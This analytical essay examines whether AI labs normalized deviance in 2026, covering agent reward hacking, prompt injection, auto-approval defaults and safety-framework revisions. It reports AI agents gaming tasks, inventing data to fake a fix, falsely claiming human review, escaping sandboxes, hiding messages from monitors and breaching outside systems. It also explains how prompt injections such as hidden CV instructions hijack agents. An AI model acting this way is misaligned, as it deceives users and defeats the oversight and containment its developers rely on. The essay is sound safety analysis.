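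A coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard and invented data to make the claim convincing. This resembles the shop example, with the user's approval as the reward instead of the grader's point. In another case, xAI's Grok told a user for months that people were reviewing his suggested edits to its online encyclopedia, but no review process existed. This could just as easily be hallucination. The researchers call all such incidents "scheming", which suggests a purpose that a screenshot can't establish.

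The count is good evidence that these things happen outside laboratories, but it can't give a rate of misbehaviour because it doesn't include the number of uneventful conversations. If twice as many people used agents in March as in October, and each was two and a half times as likely to post about a failure, reports would rise fivefold even if the models had not changed. People also tend to post their strangest experiences, and they can't report deceptions they don't notice. The researchers described most of the incidents as low-stakes.

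### Missing a sign and accepting it

The first of the four questions has a clearer answer for reward hacking than for hallucination. ExploitGym's instructions forbade what the agents did, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. OpenAI's isolation standard is the relevant one here, because normalization is about an organization relaxing its own rules, not an agent disobeying an instruction.

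OpenAI noticed some of the departures but not others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI missed the growth of cheating in its training runs, discovering it only when it looked back after the attack. The staff who responded on 27 June saw agents using a channel that they should not have had, but the run continued.

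The staff may have let it continue because agents had been leaving messages for weeks without causing visible damage, which would fit Vaughan's account. They may equally have trusted the remaining barriers, wanted the test results or lacked the authority to stop a large experiment. OpenAI has not published their reasons. If the incident log for that day cites the earlier, harmless message boards, the answer to the third question is yes. If it contains an argument that the agents could not get further, the staff made an ordinary misjudgement about security.

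OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July counts against normalization, because the company treated the intrusion as a serious breach and closed the route that the agents had used. But it restarted the tests with tasks that had no known solution and with agents that had learned in training to look for a way round them. In this respect, the repair resembles Mulloy's reliance on a higher leak-check pressure while the shuttle kept flying.

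The accepted level did not become the new standard for isolation. OpenAI shut down the research model in late July and later paused other work and tightened its rules. It is less certain whether the standard has shifted for reward hacking in general. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a problem common to every current frontier model, and it released Sol although METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any earlier public model tested the same way. That could be the start of an "elastic waistband", but one model's rate on one set of tasks does not establish a trend, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. METR has kept its own standard. It still scores cheating as failure, and it reported when that no longer gave a reliable figure.

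## Why prompt injection stays open while agents get more access

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored limits that OpenAI had set. In prompt injection, an outsider causes the problem by putting instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize an email that contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the rest of the inbox. Developers have given agents far more to do since Willison named prompt injection in 2022.

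### One stream of text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. When an application uses a model to summarize an email, it joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the email into a single sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may act on that line as though the recruiter had written it.

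Websites had a similar problem with databases, called SQL injection after the language used to send commands to databases. A site would build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed into a search box. A visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database determines what the command does before it processes the text, so it can only treat the text as something to search for.

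A language model receives its instructions and any outside text as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can label the outside text and train the model to give it less weight, but the labels are just more tokens in that sequence, and the training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the outside text but does not rule it out. A strict separation would also remove much of what people want from an agent. To answer the questions in an email or install a program as the manual describes, an agent has to let text written by other people affect its actions.

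### When an injection does damage

A chatbot with no tools that reads a malicious web page can do little worse than give a bad answer. Willison identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent can read private data, it reads untrusted content that may contain an attacker's instructions, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft.

The three conditions cover theft but not sabotage, since an agent can delete files without sending anything out. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the danger more broadly, as access to private data combined with the ability to act for the user. Browser agents usually have both. They read pages written by strangers while logged in to the user's accounts, and they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

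### Filters, training and limits

One defence is to scan incoming material for injected instructions. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A second, smaller model can look for suspicious meaning instead, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the small model fails to decode and the main model solves. Using a second model as capable as the main one would make every request slower and more expensive.

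Scanners and automated checks also raise false alarms and miss real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. A stricter check would catch more of these cases but also block more legitimate work. Most of the 52 cases probably involved overeager agents rather than attackers, but the same trade-off applies to attacks.

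Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to write injections, and trains its models to ignore them while still finishing the task. This training barely inconveniences users. It makes attacks less likely to succeed, but does not guarantee that any particular attack will fail.

David C prefers ordinary software that limits what an agent can do even after an attacker has fooled it. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes information from that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. It could not open the user's files, so an attacker would gain very little by fooling it. But it also could not look up a customer's order and reply, which may be why the user wanted the agent.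 According to The Record, a person who proposed one solution acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Isolation has a similar drawback. Anthropic calls running an agent in a closed environment safe but "high-maintenance", because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan conclude that an agent can probably be only two of three things: fast, smart and secure.

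### Whether a full solution is possible

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. He tells organizations to treat it as a residual risk, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. OpenAI admitted in the same month that the flaw may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Lang (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that by March 2026 OpenAI was comparing prompt injection to the tricks con artists play on employees. That comparison supports limiting what agents can do, because a company can't prevent every employee from being fooled but can restrict what a fooled employee can do.

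Schneier and Raghavan go further and call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but later in the same essay they make a claim that is easier to defend: nobody knows whether a model that handles trusted and untrusted text through one channel could be immune. Six months later, Schneier (2026) acknowledged in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that one developer had made progress.

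### Attack rates in 2026

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, cover three kinds of work. In the coding test, an automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a machine through its screen, the attacker could practise on the test cases directly. Professional attackers wrote the injections for the browser test. These figures are for the version of the model that reasons before it acts:

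| Test and safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, none | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, with scanner | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, none | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, with scanner | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, none | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, with scanner and action check | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

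This was a large improvement on the previous model, Opus 4.8, against which 31.5% of attempts had succeeded in the same browser test without safeguards. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers of Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may well be the one in which Opus 5 failed one scenario.

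Other developers' models did worse on attacks collected through a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks and estimated that the chance of an attacker succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later used a larger set of 1,810 attacks and reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Because Sol's result differed between the two sets, the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable.

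Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents that could use a browser. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex. With approvals switched off and no additional safeguards, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for Sol. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the approval mode. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model and did not test the protections in Anthropic's or OpenAI's own browser extensions.

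The zeros should be read with caution because, by the arithmetic used for the shuttle's 24 flights, no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with failures in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Attackers will also look for scenarios unlike those tested. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and when it published the card it was still setting up a public contest for attacks on Opus 5. Models may also behave differently under test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models said more often than its other recent models that they suspected they were being evaluated, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

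In July 2026, outside researchers were still breaking agents that people use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams did so within ten days that month, and that their targets included Anthropic's browser extension.

### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed and that each attempt is independent of the others. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99 to the power 100, so the chance of at least one success is

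1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. A rate that sounds low for one attempt is poor protection against someone who can keep trying.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of the older Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. In the coding test on Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts per scenario and broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 27.

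This clustering means that most tasks are safer than the average suggests, but the weak ones are less safe. In the computer-use test without safeguards, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who found that scenario and tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

An attacker can also reach many agents with one attempt each. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 1% chance of following it, the attacker gains control of 100 on average, even if the agents' failures are correlated. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic measured for one attempt on Opus 5, the average would be 20.

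### More agents, with fewer approvals

Anthropic first offered its browser extension as a research preview. When it launched a later version with Opus 4.5, it reported that its own test attacker, given 100 attempts per environment, succeeded with 1.4% of attacks. The old safeguards would have let through 7.6%. Anthropic had strengthened the defences, but it released the product knowing that some attacks still worked.

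Coding agents have also spread quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix about "dots" to Astra's system card. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI describes as "built to handle everything".

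Wider access doesn't by itself show that anyone has lowered a standard, since attack success rates fell over the same months. But a lower success rate may not mean fewer victims. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but agents read ten times as many hostile pages, the number of successful attacks stays the same, and each one does more damage when agents can reach more accounts.

The clearest change was in default permissions. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use the automated check instead. In October the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps on those plans.

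Vendors' warnings leave users with part of the remaining risk. The Claude Code setting that turns off every approval has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. The August announcement says the automated check "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic's documentation for another agent product says that a model's behaviour is not a security control and advises customers to restrict the agent's network access, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

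This is honest advice, and a company's security team can act on it. Someone using a browser agent to book a holiday probably can't, because a page carrying an injection may look like any other. Users also need attack rates to decide which agents to trust, but few developers published them in the spring of 2026. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

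### Who still checks

According to Anthropic's August figures, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Its earlier figure was 93%, so the share of refusals has more than halved if the company counted both in the same way. A high approval rate alone proves little, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they see.

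An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of these commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Carelessness after uneventful approvals could explain that decline, but so could boredom or tiredness. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so people guarding their own projects might do better. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that teams using the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, and agents that run for hours without interruption do more paid work.

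Many users had already stopped checking before the default changed. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of those rules allowed practically any command.

Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. An Anthropic study of February 2026 found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, as Blockchain News reported. Anthropic called this "a steady accumulation of trust", in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but cautioned that some users may just have been adjusting the product to their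 taste. People who reach 750 sessions are also heavy users, and may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Following the same people from their first session would show whether their behavior changes with experience.

The same study supports a more favourable view of experienced users, who interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks unusual. They are still supervising the agent, and their method may be better than approving commands one by one, which the testers did poorly.

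Watching an agent works well when it is slowly heading in the wrong direction and the user can undo the damage. It works less well against an injected command to send a private file elsewhere, which may finish before anyone notices and which nobody can undo. The interruption figures also don't show why people stepped in. They may have been correcting poor code more often than preventing harm.

### Normalized or accepted?

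Prompt injection fits the four questions badly. Language models have never been able to follow the old security rule about untrusted input, so an agent that falls for an injection today has not fallen below a standard that earlier models met. The change in permissions fits better. Human approval was the earlier standard, Anthropic knew it was departing from that standard, and the automated check has become the default.

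Rehberger and Willison had warned of safeguards lapsing because nothing went wrong, whereas Anthropic's stated reason was that human oversight did not work. Anthropic had compared people with the automated check, and it kept an internal log of agents' mistakes, including a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token. A company relying on an absence of visible harm would have had no need for the comparison or the log.

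Still, the standard of comparison changed. When Anthropic first described the automated check, it said the check was meant for people who were already skipping approvals, and was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. By August the question was whether the check was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Careless review had become the standard the product had to meet, much as erosion on earlier shuttle flights became the accepted limit for the next one. Unlike in the shuttle case, insisting on the old standard would have preserved it mainly on paper, because users' approvals caught only one dangerous command in seven.

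The evidence of normalization is stronger for users, but it is incomplete. Users approve more automatically as they gain experience, and they catch fewer problems as a session goes on. Convenience would explain both findings, so neither shows that users came to consider the risk acceptable because nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic's decision has some features of risk acceptance, since the company published its reasons and data. The check falls back to human approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination. But the announcement doesn't give an attack rate at which Anthropic would restore human approval as the default. Astra's system card also reports prompt injection results without setting a maximum acceptable rate.

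Full risk acceptance would need such a limit for each kind of access. An attack success rate of 2% might be tolerable for an agent that reads public web pages and can't log in to anything, but not for one that can move money. The developer would have to measure the rate with attackers who can adapt to the current model, and say in advance which test result or real theft would make it withdraw access. It would also have to tell users who covers the losses when an attack succeeds. If a later model exceeded the limit and the developer kept the same permissions because no major theft had happened yet, the developer would be repeating what NASA did after an O-ring eroded past 0.090 inch.

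## How the laboratories changed their safety rules and when they stopped work

OpenAI's system card for Astra sets no limit on prompt injection, but the company sets limits on capabilities that could cause mass harm, such as help with biological weapons. It publishes these limits in a safety framework, a document that specifies which capabilities or test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. Anthropic has one too. Barkett and colleagues propose looking for normalization in successive versions of these frameworks, since anyone can compare a rule with the one that replaced it.

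### Four mechanisms and a test

Their argument rests on three disasters: Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each they find production pressure, structural secrecy and two other mechanisms. The first, false assurance from prior success, means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The second, erosion of independent oversight, means that a regulator gradually comes to work with the companies it should be checking. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. Boeing also gave a piece of flight-control software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

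Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI laboratories. The companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China. The laboratories count good benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release makes it harder to set stricter requirements for the next. Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information. The laboratories also write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

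The point about oversight is the best supported, because the companies' own frameworks describe that arrangement. The evidence on production pressure is weaker. The paper claims that people who urge caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before the launch. Three of the four works it cites for this claim were published between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They may explain why a race would create such pressure, but they aren't evidence of what happened in a meeting at OpenAI or Anthropic.

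The choice of cases also limits the argument. The researchers chose the three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They would not have chosen an organization that had all four mechanisms but never had an accident. They concede that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

The paper acknowledges that its main weakness is that the evidence doesn't prove normalization. Departing safety staff and revised policies are consistent with normalization, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions, and "consistency is not proof". The paper adds that engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI laboratories also worry about their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The paper argues that awareness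 doesn't help if the organization stays the same, but acknowledges that this distinction is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

To distinguish learning from normalization of deviance, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking what each revision followed. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen its thresholds. If it is normalizing deviance, its revisions should follow competitive events, use more permissive language, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors.

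Timing alone can't settle this because competitive events are so common. Suppose rivals release important models at random, ten times a year on average. The chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given revision is

1 − e^(−10 × 30/365) ≈ 0.56

More than half of all revisions would therefore seem to follow a competitive event even if rivals had no influence on them. A powerful new model is also both kinds of event, since a laboratory learns from it about danger and about its competitors.

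The test also differs from Vaughan's account, in which people relax a standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. A company that openly relaxes one because a rival is catching up has decided that it would lose too much by stopping, and may still think the danger unacceptable. Its behavior is closer to that of the amoral calculator. A company's reasons for changing a rule are therefore at least as informative as the date of the change.

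### What the companies rewrote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. The table applies the proposed test to the main changes. The codes in the last column are a first attempt, and Barkett and colleagues are not responsible for them.

| Date | Document | Main change | Code |
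|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Starting point |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI limited releases to "medium" risk after safeguards | Starting point |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI replaced that limit and added a clause on rivals | Mixed |
| February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Anthropic made its pledge to pause depend on its lead over competitors | Competition |
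| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI described how it meets specific legal duties | Law |
| August 2026 | Planned revision of the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI announced stricter rules for training | Safety information |

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in 2023 and called it a "living document". The April 2025 version is harder to classify than any other entry. It dropped the limit of "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

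The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a capable model with strong safeguards could have passed under either version. OpenAI replaced a rating that outsiders could hold it to with a judgement about whether its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on a forum for AI safety research, found the new version clearer and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the reviewer complained that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

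OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This may have been a sensible simplification, or it may have been normalization of deviance, with OpenAI deleting a rule because staff had stopped using it. Internal records of how OpenAI applied the "medium" limit before April 2025 would show which explanation is right.

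Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI rejected NASA's reasoning that a lack of past disasters meant future safety. It wrote that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that this would soon change. It added in a footnote that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

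OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. It now defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said that persuasion did not meet this definition. It said it would address manipulation through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. According to Fortune, the change made mandatory tests for disinformation voluntary.

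Critics paid most attention to a clause about rivals in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

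The clause is reasonable in that withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers may protect nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere. But the clause also allows repeated adjustments. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on some scale of protection and a rival releases a model that scores 60. OpenAI could go down to 61 and still be the more careful company. If the rival then dropped to 50, OpenAI could follow to 51. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI measures the increase from the original level. Five increases of 4%, each too small to seem meaningful, compound to about 22%. NASA's engineers made this mistake when they compared each flight's erosion with what the last review had accepted instead of with the original standard.

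The promise of public acknowledgement should at least make any use of the clause visible. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This route is less conspicuous, and OpenAI did not repeat the clause's conditions for it.

Commercial pressure probably played some part in the 2025 revision. The Decoder pointed out that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. OpenAI gave "more frequent deployments" as a reason for relying more on automated tests. But competition can also raise standards, so a response to a competitor should not automatically count as normalization of deviance. For example, OpenAI noted that its new Safeguards Reports, which record how well its protections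 work, paralleled an update to Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic may have broken a rule in the first version of its policy. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, the company had promised to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and ASL-4 was still undefined in April 2026. The post calls this normalization of deviance "visible in real time". That goes too far, because Anthropic may have withdrawn the promise in an intermediate version, in which case it changed a rule rather than breaking one. Even if Anthropic did break the promise, that would not show whether it had come to think the definition unnecessary or had just found it too difficult to write.

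The same post describes how Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic disclosed this and called it "a risk we are actively monitoring". Letting a model debug its own evaluation is an obvious risk, but the post also notes that no laboratory or regulator had a rule against it, so Anthropic had no standard to depart from. The first such decision is still worth recording because Vaughan believed that the first acceptance set the precedent.

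The February 2026 change is easier to classify because the rule itself refers to competition, so there is no need to infer competition's role from dates. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor's headline, the purpose was to avoid slowing development.

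One can defend this change on safety grounds, because if only the more careful companies stop, the less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a broader version of this argument in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The argument may be right, but it makes a safety limit depend on what other developers do, and every developer that adopts it gives the others a reason to adopt it too. The change is also a deliberate, public trade-off, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the danger has shrunk. It is normalization by the proposed test, but probably not by Vaughan's definition.

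In May 2026 OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework, a public document on specific regulatory obligations. Neither explanation predicts this addition. The August revision tightened the rules after a serious attack and a worrying test result, as a learning organization would. Each of the four changes since 2023 therefore has a different code, and even if most had shared one, four changes would be too few to prove much.

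### The halts of 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a feature that laboratories' frameworks share. A company keeps its standard if it halts when its framework requires, so the important questions are whether it stops at the promised point and what it requires before it starts again.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has an unusually clear rule for Critical capability. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability.

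OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that some training and testing of Astra met the company's strictest security requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI had not yet made the promised update to the framework. On 1 September, it said that Astra did meet the Critical level, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

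Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards. It had set requirements for isolation and monitoring by 18 August, and could argue that these satisfied the framework. But it wrote them after finding the capability, while under pressure to resume work, and judged itself that they were sufficient. NASA also set its limit on O-ring erosion after erosion had occurred, but that limit permitted something the original design had ruled out, whereas OpenAI's new requirements were stricter than the ones they replaced.

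The table sets out four decisions to stop or delay work.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face attack and signs of Critical capability in Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models (20 September) | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
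| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Results of internal safety tests | No October release | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (announced 30 November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Sufficient progress on safety and security by January |

Although the August pause was short, it brought several changes at OpenAI. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the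 Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. On that account, the gap in June existed because OpenAI had never extended monitoring to research runs, rather than because it had relaxed an existing check.

Under the new rules, an apparent breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff had seen agents using a forbidden channel and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof, which is what Barkett and colleagues say NASA needed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

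In September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI dates this to 20 September and says it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The public learned of the halt on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI had disclosed separate incidents on government websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, the halt had begun five days before those disclosures, although the timing of the announcement made it look like a response to bad publicity.

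Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and restarted training on 1 October. This repair was much better than the one in early July, when OpenAI closed the route it knew about and agents had a new message board within two days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

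OpenAI still relied on its own confidence in deciding when to resume training. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, more than three weeks after restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

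OpenAI had also barred live internet access from its frontier training by the time it restarted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defended this as the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research and monitoring. It also described the company's new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

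OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withheld it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. No attack by the model is known to have preceded the decision. In November OpenAI confirmed that it holds back models like this one "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". It has since published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers would need OpenAI's test results for both models on the same measure of scope to judge whether it held GPT-6.2 to the same standard.

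Anthropic also stopped some work in the summer. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during such evaluations. The suspension looks like an ordinary response to an accident. It would be evidence of a higher standard if the resumed tests had to meet requirements that the April tests would have failed.

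Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model to strengthen its safeguards, and that Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. It plans to wait longer if the improvements are still insufficient in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued during the delay.

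In February, Anthropic loosened its written pledge to pause, and in November it delayed a major model, apparently without being obliged to. A test that coded only the policy would record the loosening and miss the delay. A company could just as easily have a strict policy and not follow it. A voluntary delay is also easier to abandon than a rule, because nobody can accuse the company of breaking a rule.

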